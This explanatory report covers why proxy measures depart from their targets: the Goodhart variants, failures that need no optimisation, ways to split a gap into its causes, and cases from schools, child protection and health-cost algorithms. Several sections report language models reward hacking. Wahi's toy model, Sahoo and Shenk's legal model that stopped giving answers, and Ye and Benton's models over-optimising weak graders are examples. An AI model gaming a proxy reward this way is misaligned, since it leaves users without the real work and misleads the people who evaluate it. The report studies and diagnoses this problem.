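# Why a proxy measure departs from its target when optimisation is not the cause, and how to choose the remedy

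## Proxies, targets and the ways a gap opens

A proxy is something people measure in place of the target, which is what they care about, usually because the target is slow, expensive or impossible to observe. Schools set tests because nobody can look directly at what a pupil has learned. Doctors running a drug trial may follow blood pressure for a year when they want to know how many patients survive the next twenty; in medicine, this kind of proxy is called a surrogate endpoint. AI developers collect human judgements of a system's answers, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, and use its scores to train the system further. The scores are a proxy for the judgements people would have given. Below, V stands for the target and U for the proxy.

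Pursuing high scores on a proxy can make it a worse measure of its target. This happens often, and much writing on AI alignment explains the gap between U and V this way. A proxy can also mislead when nobody is pursuing high scores on it, and the remedy is then different.

### One test, two sets of conditions

A school wants to know what share of the year's arithmetic syllabus each pupil can do (the target, V), and it has each pupil's percentage score on a forty-question test (the proxy, U). Before relying on the test, the school gave it to last year's pupils and also examined each of them individually and at length. Last year's pupils and the circumstances in which they sat the test are the reference conditions, meaning the population and circumstances in which somebody first checked the proxy against the target. This year's pupils and circumstances are the conditions of use.

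The gap is the error made by reading the proxy as the target. Suppose four pupils score 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent on a test, and know 50, 70, 70 and 90 per cent of the syllabus. The scores overstate their knowledge by 10, 0, 10 and 0 points, so the mean difference is 5 and the mean squared error, which averages the squares of the errors, is 50. The two summaries can disagree. If the errors were +10, −10, +10 and −10, the mean difference would be zero but the mean squared error would be 100. A head teacher could then rely on the scores for the year group's average, but would misjudge every pupil by ten points when deciding who needs extra lessons.

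For this reason, fidelity (how much one can learn about the target from the proxy) only makes sense for a stated use under stated conditions. Psychologists use a closely related idea called construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure.

Recalibration can correct some errors. It replaces each reading with the average target value among cases with that reading. If last year's pupils who scored 70 knew 65 per cent of the syllabus on average, the school can read a 70 as a 65. The correction holds only as long as this year's pupils resemble last year's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation in some reference population is limited evidence of a proxy's usefulness, which depends on how well the proxy guides the choices available where people intend to use it.

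### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Optimisation pressure is any selection, training or incentive that favours whatever scores high on the proxy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody presses on it for purposes of control. The version in common use is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." ("Target" there means a number people try to hit, which is the proxy in the vocabulary used here.)

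*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the cases into four variants. It builds on Scott Garrabrant's earlier forum post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates all four with examples about height and basketball.

- Regressional: the proxy equals the target plus noise, so choosing the highest scorers also chooses the luckiest noise, and their target values fall short of their scores. The best player at the time of the post stood only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer would probably have played worse. (Whether this variant involves any collapse is open to dispute.)
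- Extremal: selection reaches a range of extreme proxy values where the relationship seen among ordinary cases no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: somebody raises the proxy by a route that does not raise the target. A person who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball.
- Adversarial: other people, with goals of their own, learn which proxy is in use and arrange to score well on it. Aspiring professionals might lie about their height.

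In all four of these variants, somebody is selecting, intervening or competing, because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as occurring when "optimization causes a collapse of the statistical relationship" between the optimiser's goal and the proxy for it. The definition therefore excludes a measure that never had much to do with the target, a proxy whose relationship to the target weakened because the world changed for other reasons, and a proxy that has kept the same relationship but has missed part of the target since its first use. These exclusions suit the paper, which sets out to classify failures of over-optimisation, but someone who finds a gap can go wrong by assuming that one of the four variants must fit it.

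Two subcases of the extremal variant still depend on selection, although they look like exceptions. In "model insufficiency", people have learned a simplified relationship that is accurate enough in the range they observed but wrong beyond it. In "change in regime", the relationship differs from one region to another. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's design tolerance. In both subcases, selection on the proxy takes the user into the region where the proxy is inaccurate. If a storm pushes the gauge past its tolerance when nobody is selecting for anything, the reading is just as wrong, but by the paper's definition no Goodhart effect has taken place.

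Recent AI work mostly emphasises optimisation pressure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines how the correlation between proxy and goal changes as selection on the proxy grows stricter. The result depends on the tails, meaning how often very large values occur. Optimisation stays useful if very large values of the goal are more common than very large errors in the proxy. As large errors become more common than large goal values, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises this literature's shared finding as "the gap widens with pressure". That seems right, but a gap must already exist before pressure can widen it. The same paper locates the gap in the evaluator, the component that scores what the AI agents produce. Why an evaluator would be inaccurate before anyone optimises against it is a separate question.

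### "Level 0"

Garrabrant noticed the leftover case early, in a forum comment that takes sugar as a proxy for the nutrients in fruit and separates three levels of Goodhart's law. At Level 1, sugar and nutrients are closely correlated, but someone who picks the sweetest fruit still gets somewhat fewer nutrients than someone who picks for nutrients directly. Garrabrant was reluctant to call this Goodhart's law at all, since some loss is expected when using a proxy. At Level 2, one rare fruit is pure sugar. It is too rare to disturb the correlation, and a person with a mild preference for sweetness will never come across it, but a person who searches hard enough for sugar ends up with that fruit and no nutrients. At Level 3, somebody else who wants the nutrients invents candy and trades it for the fruit.

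A taste for sugar served our ancestors well but now serves us badly, because we have pure sugar and they did not. Garrabrant said that describing Level 2 this way leaves out the fact that the environment changed because people were optimising for sugar. He suggested that merely using a bad proxy could perhaps be called "Level 0".

This usefully separates a food supply altered by the pursuit of sugar, which is a Goodhart effect, from the same alteration caused by the climate, which is not. Levels 1 to 3 correspond fairly closely to the regressional, extremal and adversarial variants in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which also includes a causal variant. Level 0 has no counterpart there, and it is a rough category because it combines proxies that were bad from the start with proxies that became bad later.

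### Feedback, and proxies that fail without it

A similar exchange took place in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints a long article together with commentaries and a reply. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) proposed a single mechanism behind Goodhart's law and the many ideas related to it. It opens with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid for dead rats and later for rat tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, rats without tails began to appear in the streets, and some people bred rats for the bounty.

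On this account, two conditions create a pressure towards "proxy failure". The first is feedback, in which a regulator rewards or selects agents according to the proxy. The second is a system complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. Nobody has to cheat, since the regulator may be a brain circuit and the agents competing neural representations, as in the article's treatment of addiction. John and colleagues also concede, in passing, that a proxy reflects only the finite set of environments that shaped it, so even random change should tend to make proxy and goal diverge. Optimisation then steers the search towards the environments where they diverge.

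The psychologist Bruce Burns replied, in one of the commentaries on John and colleagues, that people's rules of thumb rely on proxies too. Someone who judges how common an event is by how easily examples come to mind has swapped a hard question for an easy one. A doctor who decides on treatment for a heart attack from three yes-or-no questions about heart rate, age and blood pressure has done the same. Such rules do fail, because blood pressure can be high for more than one reason and heavy news coverage can make a rare event easy to recall. But they do not seem to get worse with use, as a bounty on rat tails does. They meet the complexity condition but normally not the feedback condition.

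Burns's evidence for this is thin. He argues that a heuristic that degraded with use would presumably be abandoned, so the surviving ones are a filtered sample. But the narrower point holds without that evidence. High blood pressure with an unusual cause will mislead the doctor as much on the first day as on the thousandth, and nobody's reward depends on the reading.

Braganza, John and colleagues (2024), replying to commentators in *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, were unsure that heuristics belonged in their framework, partly because they want a proxy to be a single number. They accepted the objection by Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy failures in practice*, that optimisation is "not the only way in which proxies can fail", and introduced a distinction between closed and open proxy failure. In closed failure, optimising the proxy makes it worse, whereas in open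 failure the proxy is poor for reasons outside that process. Relying more on the proxy will tend to worsen a closed failure but may help in an open one, depending on why the proxy is poor.

### Three causes that need no pursuit

Open failure is still a mixed bag. It helps to divide it by what went wrong.

A proxy is poorly chosen if a better one was available and practical to use. Suppose a teacher judges how much arithmetic pupils know by how full their exercise books are, when a ten-minute quiz would have been a better guide. The pupils don't know that anyone looks at the books, so they aren't filling pages to impress. A weak proxy is not poorly chosen if there was no practical alternative. One common cause of a poor choice is that making a proxy more legible, meaning easier to read off and communicate, can lower its fidelity, as Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) note in their commentary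 on measurement in psychology.

A change of regime is a change in conditions that alters how the proxy relates to the target and is not caused by pursuit of the proxy. Suppose the school's new intake includes many children who learned arithmetic in another language. They know 70 per cent of the syllabus but score 55 because they misread the worded questions. The test is the same and no one has coached the pupils, but last year's conversion from scores to knowledge now understates what these children know. Manheim and Garrabrant's "change in regime" is a similar term, but it requires selection on the proxy to cause the change.

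A lossy proxy gives the same reading to cases that differ on the target, so no recalibration can recover the difference. If two pupils both score 70, but one knows most of the syllabus and the other knows less and guessed well, any rescaling will still give them the same score. Fernández-Dols (2024), in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, makes the much stronger claim that abstract goals such as justice or safety cannot be turned into a single concrete measure at all, and that talk of a proxy's success or failure is misplaced. Braganza and colleagues think this goes too far, and they seem right, because a measure can miss part of justice and still be useful if its users know roughly which part.

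The causes can occur together, and alongside optimisation pressure, as they do in animal welfare science. In another commentary on John and colleagues, Heather Browning and Walter Veit describe how the young discipline settled on stress markers such as hormone levels, partly because they seemed objective and easy to measure. Incentives to lower stress readings then entrenched these markers, and they attribute the resulting failure largely to those incentives. But the hormone cortisol can rise in a pleasantly excited animal as well as a frightened one, whether or not anyone has an incentive to lower it. Browning and Veit recommend adding measures of other aspects of welfare, which is a remedy for loss.

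The remedy depends on the cause. A poorly chosen proxy needs replacing. After a change of regime, users need to check the proxy against the target again in the new conditions, and recalibration may then be enough. With a lossy proxy, they need either to add a measure of what it misses or to stop relying on it for decisions that depend on the missing part. Reducing the pressure on a proxy is often sensible when optimisation caused the gap, but it makes none of these repairs.

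The diagnosis also depends on what the target is, so the target has to be named first. Braganza and colleagues treat badly validated psychological tests as an open failure if the goal is to understand the mind accurately. If the goal is to communicate valid findings, they treat the tests as a closed failure, because competition to publish then favours tests that are easy to report.

The four variants, Level 0, the split between open and closed failure, and the concern with legibility and fidelity all come from the sources cited above. The division of open failure into poor choice, change of regime and loss is this report's own working arrangement, and its categories overlap. For example, a lossy proxy is also a poorly chosen one if a less lossy proxy was available and practical to use.

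## Testing whether optimisation caused the gap

People usually discover a gap after several things have happened that could have caused it. Suppose the school finds that its arithmetic test badly overrates the pupils in its advanced class. By then the intake has changed, and the school has used the scores to fill the class. Either could have caused the gap, or the test may have overrated pupils all along. To tell which, the school has to measure the gap three times, in order.

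### Three measurements

Start with the gap in reference conditions, G₀. Next, measure the gap in the conditions of use, on cases that nobody selected or trained by means of the proxy, and call it G₁. Last, measure it in the conditions of use on the cases that somebody did select or train, G₂. Then:

G₂ = G₀ + (G₁ − G₀) + (G₂ − G₁)

This holds for any values, and it is useful because only one thing changes within each bracket. G₀ is the starting gap, G₁ − G₀ is the part due to the change of conditions, and G₂ − G₁ is the part due to optimisation.

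Suppose last year's test overstated pupils' knowledge by 5 points on average. Three in ten of this year's pupils learned arithmetic in another language and score 15 points below what they know, while the others still score 5 points too high. The average gap across the intake is now 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 15 = −1, a fall of 6 points. The school admits the top scorers to the advanced class, examines them at length, and finds that the test overstates their knowledge by 8 points, which is 9 points above the intake average. Someone who compared only last year's 5 with the advanced class's 8 would think that little had happened, because the 6-point fall from the change in intake partly cancelled the 9-point rise from selecting top scorers.

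*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) makes this kind of split in machine learning. Researchers built a new test set to resemble the one in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled images, and image classifiers scored much lower on it. The paper treats the drop as the sum of an adaptivity gap (from years of tuning against the old test set), a distribution gap (from differences between the old and new images) and ordinary sampling error. With 10,000 new images, sampling error could account for about one percentage point either way, so most of the drop had to come from the other two gaps.

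For language models, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) proposes subtracting the base model's gap, measured before any optimisation, from the optimised model's gap. This is the same as G₂ − G₁. The paper also cautions that the difference between a proxy and its target is meaningless unless both are on a common scale. A score out of ten and a survival rate, for example, would have to be converted first. Even then, the proxy and the target are worth reporting separately alongside the gap.

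### What data each measurement needs

All three measurements require observing the target itself on a sample of cases, which is normally the expensive part. These observations must also be independent of the proxy. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of how people evaluate language models, point out that if the target measure reuses the proxy's test items, judge or reward model, the two will share errors and appear to agree. Noise in the target measure can also look like a failure of the proxy, so *EvalSafetyGap* recommends measuring the target more than once.

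G₀ may already exist in the records of whoever first validated the proxy. People tend to skip G₁, but without it the other two measurements are not enough to distinguish a change of conditions from an effect of optimisation. G₁ requires a random sample from the present population, which for an AI system means outputs of the base model on the prompts people send now. The sample also has to be free of less obvious selection. For example, if a developer saved twenty versions of a model and kept the one that scored best on a benchmark, that model is already a selected case.

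Sometimes optimisation pressure affects the whole population. If every teacher in the school now coaches for the test, a random sample of this year's pupils includes the effect of coaching, and the school will wrongly count that effect in G₁ − G₀ as a change of conditions. The school then needs a group that the pressure did not affect, such as pupils whose teachers had no stake in the results.

The best evidence for G₂ comes from deliberately varying the optimisation pressure. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend changing one defined training or selection step while holding the base model, data and evaluation procedure as constant as possible. To test for a change of conditions, they recommend naming the old and new populations before examining the failures, because someone who starts with the failures can always find a shift to blame.

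### Why the order matters

In the school example, conditions changed first and selection came second. Suppose the school finds that the test overstated the knowledge of last year's top scorers by 9 points. If we count selection first, its effect is 9 − 5 = 4 points, and the change of conditions accounts for 8 − 9 = −1. The total gap is still 8 points, but optimisation's share falls from 9 points to 4.

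Both calculations are correct. Selecting on the score favours lucky guessers, as it did last year, but this year it also screens out most of the children whom the test underrates. These children make up three in ten of the intake but, on these numbers, only one in twenty of the advanced class. The second effect occurs only with both the new intake and the selection, so each calculation attributes all 5 points of it to whichever change it introduces last.

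This problem also arises in a standard method economists use to explain the difference between two groups' averages. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) illustrates it with instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. The standard method attributes the pleasure of drinking the coffee to either the powder or the water, depending on which is added last. The paper also discusses an alternative that reports their joint effect separately.

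Another solution is to average over all possible orders, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends for explaining why two runs of a forecasting system disagree. The result is called the Shapley value, after a rule from game theory for dividing a group's joint earnings. In the school example, this attributes 6.5 points to optimisation and −3.5 to the change of conditions. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) justifies averaging on the grounds that there is no theoretical reason to prefer one order over another.

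Someone diagnosing a proxy usually has a reason to prefer one order. The school wants to know how much the gap would change if it stopped selecting on the score with its current pupils, and changing conditions first gives that figure, 9 points. This is often the only order available, since the other requires somebody to have applied the same pressure in the old conditions. Where all four measurements exist, reporting the 5-point joint effect separately seems better than averaging the two orders, because the school can then see that the two changes interact. Detecting the joint effect takes a lot of data, however, because it combines four measured gaps. If the four samples are independent and equally precise, its standard error is twice that of any one gap.

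### Two proxies with the same final gap

Wahi constructed a model small enough to calculate exactly. A system can produce five outputs, and two different proxies score them.

| Output | Probability before optimisation | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
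| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A is nearly right about the common outputs but badly wrong about d and e, which are rare. Proxy B is right or nearly right about every output except a, which is worthless and makes up half of what the system produces.

Before optimisation, the average true reward is 0.3085. Proxy A averages 0.3002, a gap of about −0.01, and Proxy B averages 0.7505, a gap of 0.44. Best-of-n selection then draws many candidates and returns the one with the highest proxy score. With enough candidates, it almost always returns e under Proxy A (score 1.00, true reward 0.10) and a under Proxy B (score 0.90, true reward 0), so both gaps approach 0.9. Because the conditions have not changed, practically all of Proxy A's final gap comes from optimisation, while nearly half of Proxy B's was there before optimisation.

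Under Proxy A, selection raises true reward to a peak of about 0.680 with eight candidates, but with a hundred candidates true reward falls to 0.29, slightly worse than choosing an output at random. Wahi also models a more flexible optimiser, which multiplies each output's probability by an exponential function of its score and then rescales. Under that optimiser, true reward rises to about 0.666, then falls to 0.398 at the strongest setting. A rise followed by a fall is a sign that the proxy is informative about ordinary cases and that stronger optimisation has reached rare cases where the proxy is wrong.

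Under Proxy B, both methods reduce true reward from the start. Choosing the better-scoring of two candidates cuts it from 0.3085 to 0.18. An immediate fall like this suggests that the proxy is wrong about ordinary cases, which somebody could have found by checking a modest sample before optimising. The optimisation still did damage, since true reward would otherwise have stayed at 0.3085. Selecting less strongly would preserve some benefit under Proxy A, but under Proxy B it is best not to select at all.

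At the flexible optimiser's peak under Proxy A, the gap has grown to about 0.12 even though true reward has more than doubled. A positive optimisation term therefore doesn't show that optimisation made things worse; one also has to look at the target. Proxy A's tiny starting gap doesn't guarantee safety either, because output e turns up only once in 200 draws on average, so a check of 100 outputs has about a 61 per cent chance of missing it.

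Wahi's third optimiser can shift probabilities only along one fixed direction and by a limited amount, which roughly approximates editing a prompt. This restriction helps with Proxy A, where true reward ends at 0.603. With Proxy B, true reward ends at about 0.042 because the error is so close to the system's ordinary behaviour that even a restricted optimiser reaches it.

Wahi cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which the curve can also improve steadily, or decline and then recover, so a fall in the first few steps doesn't show where the curve will end.

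A quick way to tell the two proxies apart is to check how each correlates with true reward before optimisation. In Wahi's numbers, the correlation is 0.93 for Proxy A and −0.43 for Proxy B. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes such a check in its definition of reward hacking, the usual name for an AI system scoring well on its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Under this definition, a reward is a proxy only if it correlates positively with true reward across the behaviour of a base policy, meaning the system before optimisation. Hacking occurs only if optimising that proxy leaves true reward lower than the base policy achieved. The first condition excludes rewards that were never good proxies, such as the exact negative of the true reward, which would give terrible results if optimised. Proxy B fails this condition. Proxy A meets it, and counts as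 hacked with a hundred candidates but not at the flexible optimiser's strongest setting, where true reward is 0.398, still above the base policy's 0.3085.

### The boundary case: selection without any reaction

Selection can also produce a gap when the relationship between proxy and target does not change. Suppose the target V and the noise X are independent, each following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy is U = V + X. Among cases where U = 3, V and X contribute equally on average because they have the same distribution, so the expected target is 1.5.

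The average gap is zero across the population but 1.5 among the cases that score 3 on the measure, even though nobody has cheated, coached anyone for it or even heard of it. If somebody then selected those cases, the three-measurement split would attribute the entire 1.5 to optimisation. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, though people disagree about whether it should be called Goodhart's law.

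The argument against calling this Goodhart's law is that the proxy, a decent but imperfect guide before anyone selected on it, is no worse a guide at the top. In this model, each extra point on the proxy predicts half a point more on the target, whether the reading is 0.5 or 3, so no statistical regularity has collapsed. The gap is the error anyone should expect from an imperfect correlation, and on this view Goodhart's law ought to mean something going wrong beyond that.

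Manheim replied to this argument mainly by pointing to the paper with Garrabrant, which develops the link with an observation, known as "tails come apart", that the highest cases on one measure are seldom the very highest on a correlated one. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four, arguing that selecting on any inexact measure must produce a divergence in the tail. That shows the gap is unavoidable, but it doesn't show the collapse that their own definition of a Goodhart effect requires, so the objection seems right about the definition.

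A lower correlation among selected cases is poor evidence that anyone has gamed a measure. The correlation between U and V is 0.71 over the whole population but 0.37 among cases where U is above 2, roughly the top 8 per cent. In both groups, each extra point of U goes with an average of half a point more of V. The correlation is lower only because the selected cases have similar values of U, so the noise in V accounts for more of its variation.

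A better test compares cases with the same reading. Suppose unselected cases that read 3 have an average target of 1.5, and cases that read 3 after people learned about the measure have an average target of 0.9. The gap between reading and target has grown from 1.5 to 2.1. Regression explains 1.5 of that gap, and the remaining 0.6 needs another explanation, such as coaching. If the later cases also average 1.5, selection has only picked out high readings.

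Recalibration removes the average regressional gap by shrinking the score. Replacing each reading U with U/2, so that a 3 becomes 1.5, makes the average gap zero at every reading, and therefore for any group selected by its readings. The mean squared error falls only from 1 to 0.5, because cases with the same reading still differ on the target. The ranking doesn't change, so the same candidates win, although their scores are now more accurate. The factor of one half is specific to these conditions. If the noise had a variance of 3, the right factor would be one quarter.

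*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls a proxy with normal noise inefficient but "not doomed", because stronger selection on it still yields more of the target, but argues that this picture is too optimistic. Where very large errors are more common than very large target values, no single shrinking factor is right for every reading, and one that works for ordinary readings will leave a gap between proxy and target at the highest readings.

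### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy reward counted citations, legal jargon and words. During training it rose from about −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, 0 for none) stayed flat near zero. On 320 separate test questions, the model's accuracy fell from 50 per cent to 7 per cent, mostly because it stopped giving a final answer. The share of questions it answered in the required form fell from 90 per cent to 11 per cent.

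Sahoo and Shenk present the diverging curves as a signature of Goodhart's law. That reading suggests that the proxy tracked correctness at first and then stopped, but there is little sign that it ever did. Its formula contains no term for correctness. Style could still have happened to correlate with correctness, but the running correlation between the proxy and true rewards stayed near zero during training. The closest thing to a direct check before training used a related score for how lawyerly an answer looks, which mostly measured length. On 84 questions, higher-scoring answers were slightly less likely to be correct. One of the study's measures of over-optimisation assumes that the two rewards move together during the first tenth of training, which is itself in doubt. Laidlaw and colleagues count a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward at the outset.

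The training nevertheless did harm, most of which doesn't show in the flat line for true reward. Before training, the model got 50 per cent right and about 40 per cent wrong, for an average reward of about 0.10. Afterwards it got 7 per cent right and about 4 per cent wrong, for an average of about 0.03. A model that answers not much better than a coin toss therefore gets almost the same true reward as one that hardly answers at all. The reward was poor from the start, and optimising it then caused a loss that it didn't measure.

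How it did so is still open. Each output was limited to 256 tokens (the word fragments that a model produces), but the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words. By the second half of training, outputs averaged 250 tokens, and the instructions told the model to put its answer last. The model may have learned not to commit to an answer, or it may have run out of room before giving one. In the second case, the loss is a joint effect of the limit and the training, as in the coffee example. The limit did little harm while outputs were short, and training for length might have done little harm under a looser limit. Sahoo and Shenk say that retesting the trained model with a larger limit would distinguish between these explanations.

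In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban treat the four Goodhart variants as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", because each variant names a mechanism and a symptom alone cannot show that the mechanism was at work. They rank evidence in four levels, from weakest to strongest: a symptom, such as a proxy and a target moving apart; an association between the symptom and repeated selection; an experiment that changes the pressure and measures both the proxy and the target; and an account of the mechanism that has survived tests against rival accounts. They would allow causal language only for the top two levels. The legal study compares one model before and after a known intervention, so it can support the claim that training caused the fall in accuracy, at least for that model and that training run. It can't yet show which mechanism was responsible.

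### Estimating robustness before training

It would be better to learn how a proxy will behave under optimisation without first training a model on it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to do this while training models to write short stories and plans for alignment experiments, which are hard to grade. A strong language model stood in for a scarce human expert. A weaker model graded most of the outputs, and its grades served as the proxy reward.

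Ye and Benton base their estimate on one small step of training. Training makes an output more likely if the proxy scores it above the average for the same prompt, and less likely if below. The expert's average grade will therefore rise, to a first approximation, if the outputs the proxy scores higher are generally the ones the expert grades higher. They measure this agreement by correlating the two sets of scores within each prompt and averaging over prompts. A clear reading takes about a thousand expert-graded samples.

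The same reasoning explains the initial effects of optimisation in Wahi's model. Proxy A's correlation of 0.93 correctly predicts that the first bit of optimisation will help, and Proxy B's −0.43 correctly predicts that it will hurt. But we can't foresee the problem with output e from the 0.93, because that estimate describes the proxy on the model's current outputs, and training changes those outputs.

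Ye and Benton's results fit this. Among proxies built in similar ways, those that initially correlated more strongly with the expert's grades usually improved the model more. The weak grader's grades correlated positively with the expert's from the start, but training directly on them achieved only 8 per cent of the possible improvement on the stories and 39 per cent on the experiment plans before the expert's grades began to fall. In some later rounds, the correlation was still positive while the expert's grades were falling. Graders that had seen a few worked examples could have a high correlation and still fail sooner than graders using a written rubric.

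The correlation also shrank during training, and it tended to shrink faster for the proxies that were easier to exploit. One type of grader learned only from the expert's numerical scores, not the written reasons. Each retraining brought it sharply back into line with the expert, but within 200 steps the model was over-optimising against it again. These findings come from two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and the point at which a run went wrong varied considerably even between runs on identical data. A check made before training can reject a proxy like Proxy B, but it can't show that one like Proxy A will keep tracking the target once training starts. In the experiments that improved the grader through its prompt, Ye and Benton kept measuring the target during training, collecting about 100 new expert grades after every 50 steps.

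## Checking whether the wrong thing was measured

Wahi's Proxy B was badly wrong about ordinary outputs before any optimisation. When a proxy departs from its target like this in the reference conditions, a better measure may have been available, and the only way to find out is to compare proxies.

### Comparing the alternatives on the decision

Suppose the school has ten places in an extra arithmetic class for the pupils who know least, and proposes to pick those with the emptiest exercise books. It can check that choice in four steps. First, it writes down the target, which is the share of the syllabus each pupil can do at the start of term. Second, it states why the proxy should follow the target: pupils who know more finish more exercises, and finished exercises fill pages. Writing this out makes the link look weaker, because large handwriting fills pages too. Third, it lists other measures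 it could use, such as a ten-minute quiz or last year's test scores, and what each would require. Fourth, it examines sixty pupils at length and counts how many of the ten who know least each measure would have identified. If the exercise books identify four of them and the quiz identifies eight, the books were a poor choice, provided the school can spare ten minutes for the quiz.

The comparison should use the decision that the proxy will inform, because mistakes that matter for one decision may not matter for another. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, contrasts two cases. An emergency department can spare a quick look at a patient who turns out to be fine, so it should judge a triage measure mainly by the critical cases it misses. A care programme with few places also has to worry about admitting the wrong patients, because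 each one takes a place from somebody else.

Writing down the target is harder than it sounds. The *Playbook* describes a hospital team who say their software predicts "risk", when according to the developer's promotional material it predicts next year's spending. In another example, a clinic wants to know which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but its software predicts any missed appointment, including those that patients missed because they couldn't get there. Automated checks don't catch this mismatch because they test how well the software predicts its assigned variable, and it may predict the wrong variable very well.

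### The Oracle Test

One way to tell a bad measure from a bad prediction is to imagine that the prediction is perfect. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) call this the Oracle Test in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making*. Suppose an oracle tells you, without error, whether the predicted event will happen to each person. If something about the system still worries you, a more accurate model won't fix it.

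They proposed the test while working on a tool for the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. The tool gives them a score from 1 to 20 for how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years if they investigate.

The test separates two problems with this tool. In a reconstruction of the original model, 50 per cent of investigated Black children with a score of 20 went into care, compared with 30 per cent of investigated White children with the same score. An oracle would remove that discrepancy because it would predict each child's outcome correctly. It would not remove the second problem, which is that placement in care is a stand-in for severe maltreatment. If people report families of different races at different rates, or the county investigates them differently,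 placement may follow maltreatment more closely in one group than in another.

Three other concerns would remain even if the tool predicted placement perfectly. Staff may have to weigh things besides the risk of placement, which is again a problem with what the tool measures. They may also need to know why a child is at risk and whether intervening would help, and they can't learn either from a forecast of placement.

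The Oracle Test helps show why the county abandoned a second score, which predicted whether someone would report the child again if staff didn't investigate. Of the children whose cases staff had screened out before the tool came into use, 53 per cent were reported again within two years. A perfect forecast would therefore have flagged more than half of them, although many repeat reports have causes that don't merit the agency's involvement. A county review found that the risk of another report was a poor guide to which calls deserved investigation.

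### Health costs as a measure of health needs

The Oracle Test can suggest that a proxy is wrong, but measuring the error requires observing the target. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, did this for commercial software that helps US health systems choose patients for extra care. The programmes offer dedicated nurses and additional appointments to people with complex needs, and places are expensive. The software uses a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The target is health need, and the proxy is predicted cost.

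The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients in certain insurance contracts at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The researchers had the software's scores, the spending that followed, and medical records with diagnoses and laboratory results. They could therefore check the scores against cost and against illness separately.

The software predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients later cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same scores, with more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, where the health system automatically identifies patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8,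 a difference of 26.3 per cent.

Both results are possible because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The study suggests several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a perfect forecast of cost would have the same bias.

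This case is an unusually clear example of choosing the wrong measure. There is no sign that patients increased their medical spending to get into the programme. The sample included patients whether or not the programme had enrolled them, and the difference in illness wasn't confined to those above the cut-off. The researchers also ran checks to rule out a large effect of the programme on the health measures. A recent change in conditions doesn't explain the gap either, because researchers had known for at least two decades that spending on Black patients was lower for the same level of need.

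To estimate how many places were at stake, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. No real model could be expected to match this increase, because the swap uses health records from after the prediction.

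The researchers then checked whether a better proxy was available. They trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their label, the outcome a model learns to predict. The label was total cost for the first model, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) for the second, and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year for the third. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the patients each model ranked in its top 3 per cent. Patients picked at random would account for about 3 per cent of each outcome.

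| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of top-ranked patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict all three outcomes reasonably well, and Obermeyer and colleagues call their performance notably similar. That seems a little generous for chronic conditions, where the cost model captured 29 per cent less than the model trained on illness. But the Black share of the top-ranked group varied much more, nearly doubling from one label to another, and this would have been hard to detect from overall accuracy.

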